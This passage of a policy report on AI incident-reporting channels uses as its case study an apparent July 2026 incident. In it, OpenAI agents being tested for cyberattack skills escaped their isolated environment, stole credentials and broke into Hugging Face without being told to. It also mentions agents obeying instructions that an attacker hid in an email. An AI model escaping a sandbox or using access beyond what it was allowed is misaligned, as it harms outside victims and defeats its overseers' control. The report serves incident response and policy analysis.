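One of those failures is a practical test case for the new channels. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, without being told to do either. OpenAI describes the actions as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

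*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronological table compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, the companies' own publications, and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | How |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 July | OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory, a program the agents had exploited, about a flaw | Vulnerability report |
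| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in | Direct report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told its users and the public | Blog post |
| 16 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected | Direct contact |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials | Direct contact |
| By 22 July | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible | Public statement |
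| 27 July | Hugging Face published technical details | Blog post |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented its timeline to security specialists | Conference talk |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its findings | Public reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards removed or a freely available one.

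OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day without realising that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI found that agents had attacked its internal systems, and it began cancelling the credentials they had taken, some of which belonged to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help in revoking these, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them. According to Willison, this reply made OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

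After that, both companies were unusually open. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that by 22 July OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", and that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), so it is unclear whether it was the agency that Hugging Face had informed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explained how the agents got in, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared together with an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

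Security chiefs also shared lessons through their own network. Hundreds of them reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) before it came out on 27 July, 11 days after the first disclosure. The alliance was one of MITRE's collaborators in 2024.

Willison mentions no contact with MITRE, and there is no public sign that either company reported the incident to MITRE's initiative, though a confidential report would not leave one. Hugging Face had at least had an opportunity to hear about the initiative, because NIST had put people from Hugging Face, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance on the same panel at the May workshop. The panel was about who should do what when an incident involves AI agents.

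It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to tell a regulator. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so California's law probably required a report only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and the AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a developer has put on the market. The rules are more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. California would keep any report from OpenAI confidential.

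If both companies had reported to MITRE's initiative, MITRE would have known who they were and could have noticed that they described the same credentials. But OpenAI didn't know about its part in the incident until 19 July, and by the next day the companies had made the connection themselves. An anonymised copy of Hugging Face's report might even have slowed them down, because OpenAI needed to know which company to contact. Hugging Face also had to warn its users, so it couldn't have kept the incident confidential for long. A fairer test of MITRE's scheme is a case where the victim has no such need to go public, such as a bank that discovers and stops an attack on an internal assistant.

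### Attack, accident or both

The companies would have had trouble choosing a category for their reports. On 16 July Hugging Face didn't know whether a criminal was directing the agents, so it could reasonably have suspected misuse, which MITRE's initiative doesn't cover. Four days later the same event looked like an accident at OpenAI. It could also have counted from the start as an attack on an AI system, if MITRE's definition includes the computers that run a site hosting AI models.

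The table shows how the two companies' sides of the event fit three sets of categories.

| Categories | Hugging Face's side | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's initiative | An attack, if the platform counts as an AI system | An accident |
| Raunak and Cihon | AI under attack, if AI systems were at risk | A malfunction |
| October 2026 key practices | A cybersecurity incident | An SI control incident |

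The October practices fit best because the agencies wrote them after the break-in and allow one event to be both. OpenAI's view changed in a similar way. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the case mainly as a security issue and later understood that the models had resorted to *misaligned* strategies, meaning ones their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks.

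MITRE's techniques would work better here than for a doctor's mistake. The agents stole credentials and exploited flaws much as a human intruder would, so an analyst could encode those steps in the usual way. The only change would be to accept an AI agent as the adversary. Banerjee and Aarne already list misaligned agents as a possible threat, alongside governments, insiders and terrorists.

Incidents are harder to count when two organizations report the same one. If OpenAI reported an accident and Hugging Face reported an attack, MITRE would count the event twice, once in each category, unless someone linked the reports. Recipients would also need that link to learn both why the agents attacked and how the victim noticed.

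Intent can also change an event's category. NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat an agent's action as a control incident if it mainly resulted from instructions that an attacker planted. Suppose a supplier's AI agent copies files from a hospital's network. This is a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if it was obeying an instruction that an attacker hid in an email. The hospital sees the same copying in both cases and may never get access to the agent's logs. A form for victims should therefore let them answer "unknown" and correct the category later.

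### Whether more channels help

One argument for having many channels is that their users need different things. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may want to discuss a dangerous capability that they wouldn't describe to a bank. A regulator needs the company's name and an account of the harm, while a security team needs technical traces quickly. Some useful information concerns behaviour that wouldn't ordinarily count as an incident. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing unwanted behaviour by its models, including cases that caused no harm and may have happened only once. THE Journal notes OpenAI's warning that such reports don't show how often the behaviour occurs.

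The opposing worry is that organisations report few incidents, and adding channels leaves each with a smaller share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit the same weakness at 60 companies, one victim in ten reports it, and an analyst needs four reports to recognise the pattern. A single channel would receive six reports, which is enough. If three channels split them evenly, each would receive two, which is too few for its analysts to recognise the pattern.

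More channels could still be better if they persuaded more victims to report. If one victim in five reported, there would be 12 reports, and each of the three channels would get the four it needed. The disagreement is partly about whether a new channel attracts new reports or diverts them from other channels. SAFE, if it opens, will probably do some of both, because its draft covers much the same incidents as MITRE's initiative. The Forum diverts fewer reports from MITRE, since three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have never been among MITRE's named collaborators.

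Channels could also pass reports on to one another. FLARE-AI already lets a reporter send one report to several places, and MITRE's use of STIX would make it easier to exchange reports with other security organisations. Getting permission is probably harder than the technical work. A company that trusts MITRE with its name hasn't agreed to share it with NVIDIA's alliance or CISA, and each additional organisation that handles a report gives readers another chance to work out who sent it.

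Forwarding can have legal effects too. FMF warns against designing voluntary sharing in a way that "inadvertently" triggers reporting obligations. For example, a bank might tell an exchange that an AI agent has disrupted its payments, and the developer of the agent's model might read the message. The developer would then know about a possible serious incident, so its reporting deadline under European rules may start. Its lawyers might then check every message before staff can read it, or keep the company out of the exchange.

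The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they are the companies the duties apply to. A developer shouldn't be able to keep a serious incident from the authorities just because it learned of the incident in confidence. But the Forum's concern is reasonable where a vague early warning would trigger the same deadline as a confirmed incident. The Forum also cautions against deadlines that leave too little time for analysis. In the Hugging Face case, for example, a full report from OpenAI on 19 July would have described an attack on OpenAI's own systems and missed the outside victim. Allowing a short first notice with a later update, as the EU's code of practice does, would address most of these concerns.

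MITRE could reduce the risk for its members by telling them which receivers develop AI models and what those receivers must pass on to regulators. A bank could then decide whether to leave out the name of the model, which would make the warning less useful to everyone else who runs it.
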